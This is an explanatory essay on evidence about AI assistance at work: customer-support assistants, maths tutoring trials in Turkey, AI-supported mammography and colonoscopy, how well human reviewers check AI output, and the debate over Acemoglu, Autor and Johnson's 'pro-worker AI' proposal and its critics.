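Some important effects did depend on the design of the two products. At the software company, workers could discard the assistant's bad suggestions before customers saw them, and novices could learn from the good ones. When a chatbot answers customers directly, no novice learns from its answers and customers see its mistakes. Training the assistant on the best workers' chats also largely determined who would benefit.

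But managers decided how to use the time the assistant saved. They could have kept every worker and answered customers sooner, or cut staff and kept waiting times the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or total employment at the company, so they couldn't tell which it chose. Klarna's managers likewise decided to offer customers a human and look for a new source of support workers, while the chatbot kept handling the same share of inquiries.

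Managers also control how much of the gain reaches workers as pay. They estimated that bonuses, mostly for speed and solved problems, made up 20% to 40% of a typical support worker's take-home pay. They thought the assistant had probably raised these bonuses, but said that companies commonly raise the targets when too many people meet them, in which case workers would solve more problems for the same money.

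The best workers may fare worst under the assistant. Their chats helped train the model to assist everyone else, but their own output didn't rise, and their experience became less valuable once novices using the assistant could perform as well after two months as others did after six months without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay workers for the examples they provide. Payment would give the best workers a share of the gains and a reason to keep writing good replies, which future versions of the assistant will need. It would not stop a company from using the same chats to train a chatbot that replaces the workers.

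## Maths tutoring and medical screening: what help does to human skill

People who use an AI assistant need enough skill to notice when it is wrong. Using the assistant might build that skill, as it seems to have done for some support workers, or it might let people get by without learning it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, came out in 2024, and the journal PNAS published the final version in 2025.

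The experiment ran in autumn 2023 and consisted of four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic the class had already studied, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without books or computers. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their textbook and notes. Others could use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window. The rest used a tutor built on the same model. This tutor had the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints and not the answer.

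The textbook group's average scores in this table come from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The other scores are those averages plus the estimated effect of each kind of AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Open chatbot | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
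| Tutor that gave hints | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no clear difference) |

The loss from the open chatbot is statistically significant but imprecise. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points.

When the researchers gave the chatbot each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it answered correctly in only 51% of attempts. But its reasoning errors had no clear effect on how well pupils later did on the matching exam problem. Copying more likely explains the lower exam scores, since the pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?" Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which would raise practice scores, but pupils could copy just as easily.

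Unlike the chatbot, the tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them from students. The experiment did not test these two differences separately. Since the chatbot's errors seem to have had little effect on exam results, withholding the answers probably prevented the harm.

Even so, the tutor did not teach pupils more than a textbook did. It more than doubled their practice scores without improving their exam scores, so work done with AI is a poor measure of what someone has learned. Pupils with the tutor wrongly thought it had improved their exam performance, and those with the chatbot did not realise they had done worse. METR's programmers similarly misjudged their own speed. The exam came straight after practice, so the experiment doesn't show how much pupils remembered weeks later.

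### Giving the advice to the teacher

An AI can also advise the teacher and leave the pupil to do the work. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Tutor CoPilot* with 783 tutors at a company that teaches maths by text chat. The 1,013 pupils were in grades 3 to 6 in a southern US school district. When a pupil made a mistake, about half of the tutors, chosen at random, could press a button to get three suggested replies. They could edit a suggestion, ask for another or ignore them all, and the pupil never saw the tool.

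Each session could end with a short test on the topic, which pupils had to pass to move on. The pass rate was 62% for pupils whose tutors lacked the tool and 66% for those whose tutors had it. Among the lowest-rated third of tutors, the rates were 56% without the tool and 65% with it, while the best tutors gained little. The researchers estimated that using the tool raised the chance of passing by 14 percentage points, compared with 4 points for having access to it, which implies that tutors with access used it in only about three sessions out of ten.

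Tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their reasoning more often and gave empty praise such as "Good job" less often. This plausibly explains the better results, and suggests that the tool improved the teaching rather than just supplying answers.

The evidence on lasting learning is much weaker. Wang and colleagues originally planned to judge the tool by end-of-year maths scores, but found no significant improvement in them. A real effect would have been hard to detect, because the trial lasted only about seven weeks and pupils kept switching between tutors who had the tool and tutors who didn't. The researchers also left it to future work to test whether tutors would keep their better habits without the tool.

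Giving AI to teachers does not always help. In spring 2025, Alp Sungu, one of Bastani's co-authors, ran an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a Turkish chain of private schools. The draft paper is titled *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*. Sungu told FutureEd that teachers were potentially using AI to generate lesson plans and homework with very little input, and that the results weren't good enough. Tutor CoPilot users had to choose a reply that fitted a pupil's mistake, which may have required more thought than accepting a finished worksheet.

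### Half the reading work in breast screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace one of them for most women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results for 105,934 women, whom the researchers had randomly assigned to either method in 2021 and 2022.

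The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. A person therefore read every mammogram, but most of them only once.

The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening.

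| | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial set out to show that the AI method was not much worse than the usual one, and it did. The headline claim that it cut interval cancers by 12% is too strong, because the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The higher share of cancers found at screening is better evidence of a benefit, since that difference was statistically significant.

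Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI method found 29% more cancers at screening. The figures in the table give the same increase. With about 53,000 women in each group, they imply about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without. They also imply roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without.

The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited.

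The radiologists' reading work fell by 44% in the trial, close to the 50% that this design would have saved if every mammogram had been read once instead of twice. The number of mammograms would have to grow by 79% (1/0.56 ≈ 1.79) for the hours of reading to stay the same. With the assistant for support workers, only 15% more questions would have been needed to keep everyone busy.

### Radiologists' jobs and pay

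The effect on radiologists' jobs depends on how much other work they have. Gommers said in a statement quoted by AJMC that the time saved could ease the pressure on radiologists and let them do other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. ecancer reports that the researchers see staff shortages as one reason to adopt the method. A hospital with a long waiting list can easily use the extra hours, but one without a backlog might hire fewer people.

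The predicted collapse in radiologists' jobs has not happened so far, at least in the United States. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Deena Mousa's article *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (*Works in Progress*, 2025) reports that demand has grown. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and had unusually many vacancies for radiologists. Radiologists' average income was about $520,000, up 48% from 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same decade, so the real increase was closer to 10%.

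One reason is that radiologists do much more than read images. Mousa cites a study in which reading took only 36% of their time. At that rate, even a 44% cut in all their reading would free only about 16% of their working hours, and demand for scans could easily grow enough to fill that time.

The American figures are weak evidence about what the Swedish method would do to jobs. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to remove. The figures also cover all radiologists. They show only that growing demand has so far outweighed whatever work AI has saved.

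### Whether experienced doctors lose their skill

The MASAI results don't show how well the radiologists would read mammograms if they lost the AI. Researchers have studied that question in colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can become cancerous. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

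Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, all of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen, switching it on or off according to the date. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, comparing those from about three months before the clinics introduced it with those from the three months after.

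The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. With the AI switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than their unaided rate a few months earlier.

Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who get used to the AI become less attentive when it is off. They also point out that this could make AI look better in randomised trials than it is, if the doctors in the comparison group already rely on it.

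The study has serious weaknesses, though. It did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the clinics' workload rose from 795 examinations to 1,382. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who says that tiredness or lack of time could explain the fall and doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

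Another explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. If those people were healthier, the unaided detection rate would have fallen without any loss of skill, and the AI would have partly restored it, which matches the results. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, and the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. But they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination, so they could not fully rule out this explanation.

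van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, suggest that doctors may not lose skill so much as direct it elsewhere. A doctor who expects the AI to spot growths might concentrate on exposing the whole surface of the bowel to the camera. This is harmless as long as the AI works, but the doctor still needs to be able to spot growths when it fails. In their published reply, the Polish researchers described their own study as hypothesis-generating.

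Studies with more data have not found the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

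| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting change in either group. The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but they were no better without it afterwards than they had been before. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is narrow enough that a fall as large as the one in the Polish study is unlikely, although the two studies counted different things. The result for inexperienced doctors is less certain because some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the final period.

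*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better even without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of the AI system.

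The evidence that experienced colonoscopists lose their skill is therefore weak. There is stronger evidence that people may fail to learn a skill, because Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment and tested their pupils without AI. This makes trainees a bigger worry for hospitals than senior doctors.

Even so, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in an American survey feared losing skills through reliance on AI (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). Others think some skills can safely disappear. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted by Tanner (2026) in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, once feared that young surgeons trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it. This is a good argument for giving up skills that a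 new method has made unnecessary, but not for giving up skills that people need to check the AI for mistakes.

### Why teams often do worse than the AI alone

Even a skilled person can make an AI's answers worse by changing correct ones. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

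The average includes both gains and losses. Adding the AI improved the result when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made it worse when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, while MIT Sloan reports that combinations were more promising for creating content. The experiments date from between 2020 and mid-2023, before today's models, but as AI gets better at more tasks, adding a person is likely to make results worse more often.

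Trials with doctors show a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could consult a language model and 74% for those with only ordinary resources, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access therefore had much better answers available but mostly did not benefit from them.

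Later trials found larger gains for doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors who used GPT-4 to plan patients' care did better than those without it, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial with 70 clinicians, accuracy was 85% for those who saw the AI's opinion first, 82% for those who gave their own opinion first, and 75% for those with ordinary resources. But neither trial found that doctors and AI together were clearly better than the AI alone.

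*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (November 2026) reports a small test in which nine primary care physicians wrote plans, then revised them after seeing an AI's advice. The plans followed 50.5% of the relevant guidelines before the advice and 70.0% after. The physicians often chose among the AI's suggestions instead of accepting them all, and very few of their changes made a plan worse. More than half of the cases involved hospital or specialist care outside their usual work, which left a lot of room for the AI to help.

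Doctors could fail to benefit because they ignore good advice or because they follow bad advice. In a review summarised by epocrates, a medical reference service, 75% of the studies on the subject showed signs that people distrust advice from algorithms, and experts distrusted it most. Other experiments show the opposite problem. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI that became steadily less reliable. By the end it was always wrong, and the physicians' accuracy had dropped from about 81% to about 58%. They were evidently not just copying the AI, or they would have got every answer wrong. But only 12.5% mentioned without being asked that it had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

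A popular remedy is to make people form their own view before they see the AI's answer. MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act* recommends this for the design of assistive tools. In the heart-sound trial it did not help, and in the final stage the physicians who answered first did worse, at 52% compared with 65%. The trial with 70 clinicians also found little difference between answering before and after seeing the AI's answer. Explanations aren't a dependable remedy either. In an experiment cited in *AI Consilium*, biased AI advice still misled clinicians when they could see a visual explanation of it.

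### When a reviewer makes the result better

How much a reviewer adds depends on the mistakes the reviewer corrects and the right answers the reviewer spoils. Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes, but changes a share *s* of its right answers to wrong ones. The accuracy of the two together is:

accuracy = *a* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

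This is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if *a* is less than *c* / (*c* + *s*). If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer has to correct its mistakes at more than nine times the rate of spoiling its right answers, and at 99%, more than 99 times. Even with no loss of skill, a reviewer who was useful when a hospital bought its AI can therefore become harmful as the AI improves, just as human players did in advanced chess.

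An experiment with radiologists provides figures for the formula. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with advice that supposedly came from a new AI system. The advice was right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, assuming the radiologists would react the same way to a more accurate system.

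| Radiologists | Right when the advice was right | Right when the advice was wrong | AI accuracy above which review lowers accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

Experience made a large difference, but even the very experienced radiologists would have lowered the accuracy of an AI that was right more than 72% of the time. The formula weights all mistakes equally, but in cancer screening a missed tumour is much worse than a false alarm. A reviewer who catches some tumours the AI missed may therefore be worth having even if overall accuracy falls.

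Reviewers are most valuable when they make different mistakes from the AI. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups that mixed people and machines did better than groups of only people or only machines. If a doctor and an AI each miss 20% of tumours for unrelated reasons, they will both miss only 4% of them. That benefit shrinks if the doctor sees the AI's answer and tends to agree with it. A hospital could preserve the benefit by collecting the two opinions separately and sending any disagreement to another doctor, although this would use up much of the time the AI was meant to save.

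Good reviewers may also be hard to find for the cases that most need them. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians working without AI chose the best treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in only 47.1% of decisions about complex cases. The researchers had picked complex cases for the experiment because their model also did worse on them. Specialists may be better able to judge an AI's advice, but they often gain less from it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but made no difference to specialists.

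Human review is a safeguard if the reviewer has knowledge the AI lacks, enough time to examine the case and the power to stop a wrong decision. A tutor who knows the pupil can meet these conditions, as can a radiologist who examines the whole mammogram. If the reviewer sees only the AI's conclusion, has seconds to approve it or never learned to do the task unaided, review is a formality that mainly provides someone to blame for mistakes.

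Employers can find out which kind of review they have by measuring both *c* and *s*. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with it switched off. Hospitals could also add cases with known errors to the normal workload and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

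## The proposal for pro-worker AI and its critics

If AI lets people with less training do doctors' work, a hospital can pay less for its doctors' skills even while keeping those skills sharp. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's 2026 paper on pro-worker AI is mostly about how much employers will pay for what workers know.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that expertise earns high pay only if some valuable activity requires it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep people safe by directing traffic, but in the United States the guards typically earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn a crossing guard's job within three days, while a controller needs years of classes and thousands of hours of apprenticeship, so crossing guards can't fill in when an airport is short of controllers. AI can therefore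 lower people's pay without taking their jobs, by making their knowledge unnecessary or by giving it to everyone.

### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds, with examples mostly from an electrician's work. All five raise output per hour, but they differ in how they affect the value of expertise and labour's share, the part of income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of machines and software.

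| Kind of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Labour's share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | About the same | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | About the same | Unclear |
| Automation | Robot that installs cables | Down | Down | No |
| New task-creating | Computer networks, fibre optics | Up | Up | Yes |
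| Expertise-levelling | Fingertip sensor that replaces a blood test | Up for newcomers, may fall for experts | Up or down | Unclear |

Most assistive tools fall into the unclear rows. An electrician who strips cable faster needs the same knowledge as before, but the work gets cheaper, so electricians' earnings depend on how much more of it customers buy, as with the support workers. The assistant that passed on the best support workers' methods to novices was expertise-levelling, because it helped beginners and made veterans' experience less rare.

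Automation lowers labour's share wherever it happens, but the damage to expertise depends on which tasks it replaces. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but resisted AI partly through a long strike in 2023 because it threatened the storytelling that studios pay them for.

New tasks are different because they create demand for knowledge that hardly anyone has yet. Computer networks gave electricians more complicated systems to plan and repair, and there were no established network installers to displace. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that didn't exist in 1940. They think new tasks are the main reason labour's share of income rose for most of the 20th century despite much automation.

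"Unambiguously pro-worker" is still too strong a description of the history of new work since 1940. Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared mostly in the same kinds of occupation as existing work, including factory and office jobs. After 1980, much of it was professional, technical or managerial and often required far more education, so it did little for the factory and clerical workers who had lost their jobs to automation.

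The argument also assumes that people will do the new tasks. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, and automation now threatens many of them. A general-purpose agent could take over new tasks before anyone has built a career on them. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that AGI is probably distant but admit they can't rule it out. Their case for new tasks weakens as AI becomes more general.

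### From aircraft mechanics to patent examiners

Acemoglu and colleagues apply their test to three imaginary products for aircraft mechanics. One, the Automator, would guide anyone through an inspection, and it counts as automation even though a person still does the physical work. Another, the Assistant, would advise trained technicians and let them handle rare faults they otherwise couldn't. But it would also help junior technicians do jobs once reserved for veterans, which may lower the veterans' pay.

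The third product, Liftoff, teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, first through simulated repairs and then with advice on the job. Only Liftoff clearly passes the test, because spaceflight is growing and has almost no experienced technicians to undercut. It will stop passing once today's trainees are established, because a new version will then bring them competitors. Acemoglu and colleagues accept this as ordinary competition, but it would be hard to write a grant or a law around a test whose result changes when the product succeeds.

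Real products are harder to classify. In 2021 the US Patent and Trademark Office began giving its examiners AI search tools, including one called More Like This. An examiner picks a relevant document, and the software finds others about the same idea, even if they are worded differently. Searches that used to take hours now take seconds, and by June 2024 almost 80% of examiners had used at least one of the AI search features. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call More Like This pro-worker, because examiners could use the time saved for deeper comparisons that weren't feasible before. If examiners only do the same work faster, the tool may just save labour.

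The best evidence of a benefit comes from a very narrow tool. In 2024 a delivery platform in China added software that converts speech to text and back, so that couriers with impaired hearing could talk to customers by phone. These couriers had been getting more bad reviews than others with similar experience. The gap then closed, and they went on to do better than couriers without the impairment. Acemoglu and colleagues count this as pro-worker AI, but by their own table it looks more like expertise-levelling, since it let a new group do an existing task.

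Empowerment Companion also illustrates the employer's role. A social enterprise uses this app with workers who have disabilities. It guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results by camera. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that its technology differs little from that of Amazon Flex, the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They consider only Companion potentially pro-worker, because its makers designed it to support workers' independence. They can't say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

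### How accurate a collaborator has to be

Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that today's AI is better suited to collaboration than to automation. Nobody would accept a robotic surgeon that failed during an operation, but a stethoscope helps a doctor even though it doesn't reveal every illness.

Having a worker check an AI's answers can greatly reduce how accurate the AI needs to be. Suppose a right answer saves ten minutes, an unnoticed wrong answer wastes 1,000 minutes, and a worker needs one minute to check each answer. An AI acting alone must be right more than 99% of the time to save any time overall. If a worker checks its answers and catches every mistake, the AI only has to be right more than 10% of the time, because a wrong answer wastes just the minute spent checking it.

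This advantage disappears quickly if the worker misses mistakes. If the worker misses one in 20, the AI has to be right 85% of the time. In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists were wrong about four times out of five when the AI's advice was wrong. At that rate, the AI would have to be right almost 99% of the time, nearly as often as an AI acting alone would have to be. An unreliable AI is therefore useful mainly to people who already know the job well. This supports the paper's emphasis on expertise, but not the idea that any human check is enough.

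### Why companies might automate anyway

Acemoglu and colleagues believe that much of the effort in AI goes into automation rather than collaborative tools, though they admit that the evidence for this is anecdotal. They blame the incentives of both buyers and developers, which would explain why companies aren't already competing to buy collaborative tools even if the tools are useful.

Their best economic argument is that a firm can profit from automation that lowers output if its workers earn more than they could elsewhere, often because a profitable product depends on what they know. Suppose a firm has sales of $100 million and pays its workers $60 million, although they could earn only $45 million in other jobs. Its profit is $40 million. A new system makes the workers easy to replace but lowers sales to $95 million. If the firm can now cut pay to $45 million, its profit rises to $50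 million, before the cost of the system. The owners gain $10 million, the workers lose $15 million and the economy loses $5 million of output. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do target highly paid tasks of this kind for automation. Managers may also automate to weaken a union.

Large AI companies have experience selling automation software, and start-ups build what those companies or their customers want. Workers may also resist tools that require them to learn new skills. Acemoglu and colleagues think ideology matters too, because many computer scientists regard AGI as the field's highest goal. MIT Sloan quotes Acemoglu as calling this ambition "the enemy of pro-worker AI".

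The paper considers nine policies, which fall into two groups. Four of them use public money and expertise:

- steer AI in health care and education towards supporting staff
- hire AI experts across government
- fund research on collaboration between people and AI
- offer prizes for which developers compete

The American government has a lot of influence as a buyer. Its insurance programmes paid 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion health care bill in 2023, and public money covers about 92% of spending on schools. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties, the share of hospitals with electronic health records rose from about 10% to nearly 100% within a decade.

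The other five policies change the rules for companies:

- tax spending on workers and spending on equipment or software equally
- enforce competition law against dominant AI companies
- give workers a say in how employers use AI
- give people rights over the expertise that AI learns from them
- loosen occupational licences

Looser licensing rules would let a nurse with an AI tool do some of a doctor's work. That might be good for patients and nurses, but it is expertise-levelling, which the paper's table doesn't list as clearly pro-worker.

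### Expertise that is both common and valuable

The economist Joshua Gans also wants technology to leave workers better off, but he thinks the definition of pro-worker AI contradicts itself. A pro-worker tool has to expand what workers can do, which spreads expertise. It also has to make that expertise more valuable, which normally means keeping it scarce.

His main example is education. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well. Mass schooling took away their advantage, and nobody says it was bad for workers. But schooling lets more people do what only experts could do before, so by the paper's test its effect on workers would be unclear.

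The contradiction is only partial, because expertise can spread and still become more valuable if demand for it grows faster than the number of people who have it. The job title "data scientist" dates from around 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median pay of $113,000. Acemoglu and colleagues rely so heavily on new tasks because such tasks can create this kind of demand.

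Gans does show how strict the test is, since a technology passes only if it makes no group of workers worse off. Ride-hailing apps fail because they let almost anyone with a car compete with American taxi drivers and chauffeurs, whose average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the national average between 2000 and 2018. The number of drivers grew from about 289,000 to 780,000 according to the paper's notes, a rise of 170%, although the main text gives 60%. With either figure, the drivers' total earnings rose relative to the average wage, by roughly 120% or 30%. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge both that established drivers lost and that many newcomers preferred the work to their alternatives. Gans would ask why the established drivers' losses should decide what counts as pro-worker.

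He also objects that economists should identify a market failure before asking governments to favour one technology. Pollution is a clear case, because the price of fossil fuels leaves out the harm they do. He finds no equally clear link between the failures the paper discusses and its nine policies. This objection is unfair to the tax proposal, which addresses a specific bias in what companies pay for labour and software. It applies much better to the prizes and research grants, because nobody has measured how far the market underinvests in collaborative tools.

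*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that officials lack the knowledge to pick winning technologies or foresee their effects. Satellite navigation, for example, helped to create ride-hailing and delivery apps, which few planners would have predicted. But a government that pays for almost half of health care influences which tools hospitals buy, whether or not it intends to.

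### Cash machines, iPhones and bank tellers

The institute also says that cash machines helped to preserve bank tellers' jobs even though they did part of the tellers' work. They made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), drawing on an essay by David Oks, adds in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that tellers' jobs declined later, when the iPhone, which nobody designed to replace tellers, made mobile banking possible and customers stopped needing branches.

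Tadepalli concludes that the effect on workers depends on the economy rather than the technology. Fertiliser, for instance, helps farmers grow more without automating any of their tasks. But people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers. In other industries, automation can lower prices and increase sales enough that employment rises. Even an AI that could only assist people would make some products cheaper and others obsolete, and no designer could prevent every resulting job loss.

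The iPhone is a weaker example than Tadepalli suggests. He says it certainly meets the paper's definition of a pro-worker technology, but a banking app lets customers make transfers and deposits without a teller, which is automation in the paper's terms. The case shows how hard it is to predict where job losses will come from, but not that the kind of technology is irrelevant.

Acemoglu and colleagues already accept part of the criticism. They describe pro-worker AI as a different vision of how to use existing and future technologies, rather than a fundamentally different technology. Johnson describes it in MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained* (June 2026) as deploying AI in a way that increases demand for human expertise. That definition concerns employers' decisions more than products, so it is harder to see what a developer should build.

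Tadepalli is right that demand helps determine employment, but for a given level of demand, the design of a tool helps determine how much of the work goes to people, as with the suggestion tool and the chatbot in customer support.

His most practical objection is that governments can't sensibly fund or buy "pro-worker" tools, because nobody can certify a tool as pro-worker without knowing how it will change the economy. A research grant for patent software, for example, couldn't guarantee how the patent office would use the time saved. A government could first run trials in some offices or schools and measure pay and hiring there. This would show a tool's direct effects, but not the effects of a change like mobile banking that removes the need for the office.

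Tadepalli considers the policies that change market incentives coherent, but calls them redistribution. The proposed tax, however, would influence technology as well as redistribute its proceeds. If software becomes more expensive relative to staff, companies will have a reason to buy different tools, and developers will have a reason to make them.

He also thinks AI companies like to talk about augmentation because it sounds better than admitting they plan to automate almost all work. He quotes a May 2026 post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promising "tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". That promise is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

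### Building AI for collaboration

Acemoglu made a broader case in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay in the first issue of *The Humanist Review of AI*. 虎嗅 reproduced it in Chinese as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). He argues that people learn from a few examples, from experiments and from one another, while AI finds patterns in enormous amounts of data. Because their strengths differ, he expects more from combining the two than from making AI imitate people.

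Acemoglu also thinks job losses will come slowly. Two years earlier he had estimated that AI would take over no more than 5% of human work within ten years. He expected that by the end of the 2020s AI would be able to do simple office and cognitive tasks, about 20% of the economy's work, but that companies would automate only a quarter of those tasks within the decade. He admits that models have since improved faster than he expected. The coding agents that rewrote whole programs in 2026 already do much more than simple office work, so the 20% is probably too low. His assumption that companies take years to reorganise around a new technology has held up better.

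His example of slow progress is speech recognition. In 1997, when an injury left him unable to type, he began using Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was already almost 95% accurate. After a series of takeovers and a bankruptcy, the consumer version barely improved for two decades, even though the underlying technology did. Acemoglu concludes that a breakthrough helps people only if someone also builds good applications and improves them in response to users. The same history could support Gans's view that useful tools are missing because of bad business decisions rather than a general bias towards automation.

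In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, try to say what developers should build. They think too much AI research aims at replacing people, partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the culture of computer science.

Their first research problem is to make "white box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainty as they work, so that a person can step in before they finish. To train such agents, developers need records of how people do a job as well as the finished results. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, with none of the sketches and revisions, can produce a new painting but can't guide a painter through the steps. Public code repositories contain records of how programmers work, but lawyers and doctors have nothing comparable.

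Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine coding agents that produced only finished programs in machine code, which people can't easily read. Programmers could do little except accept or reject the result, and the agents would replace their skills instead of extending them. Another research problem is speed. Slow agents make people delegate rather than converse, as they would have to with a colleague who left the room for 20 minutes after every question.

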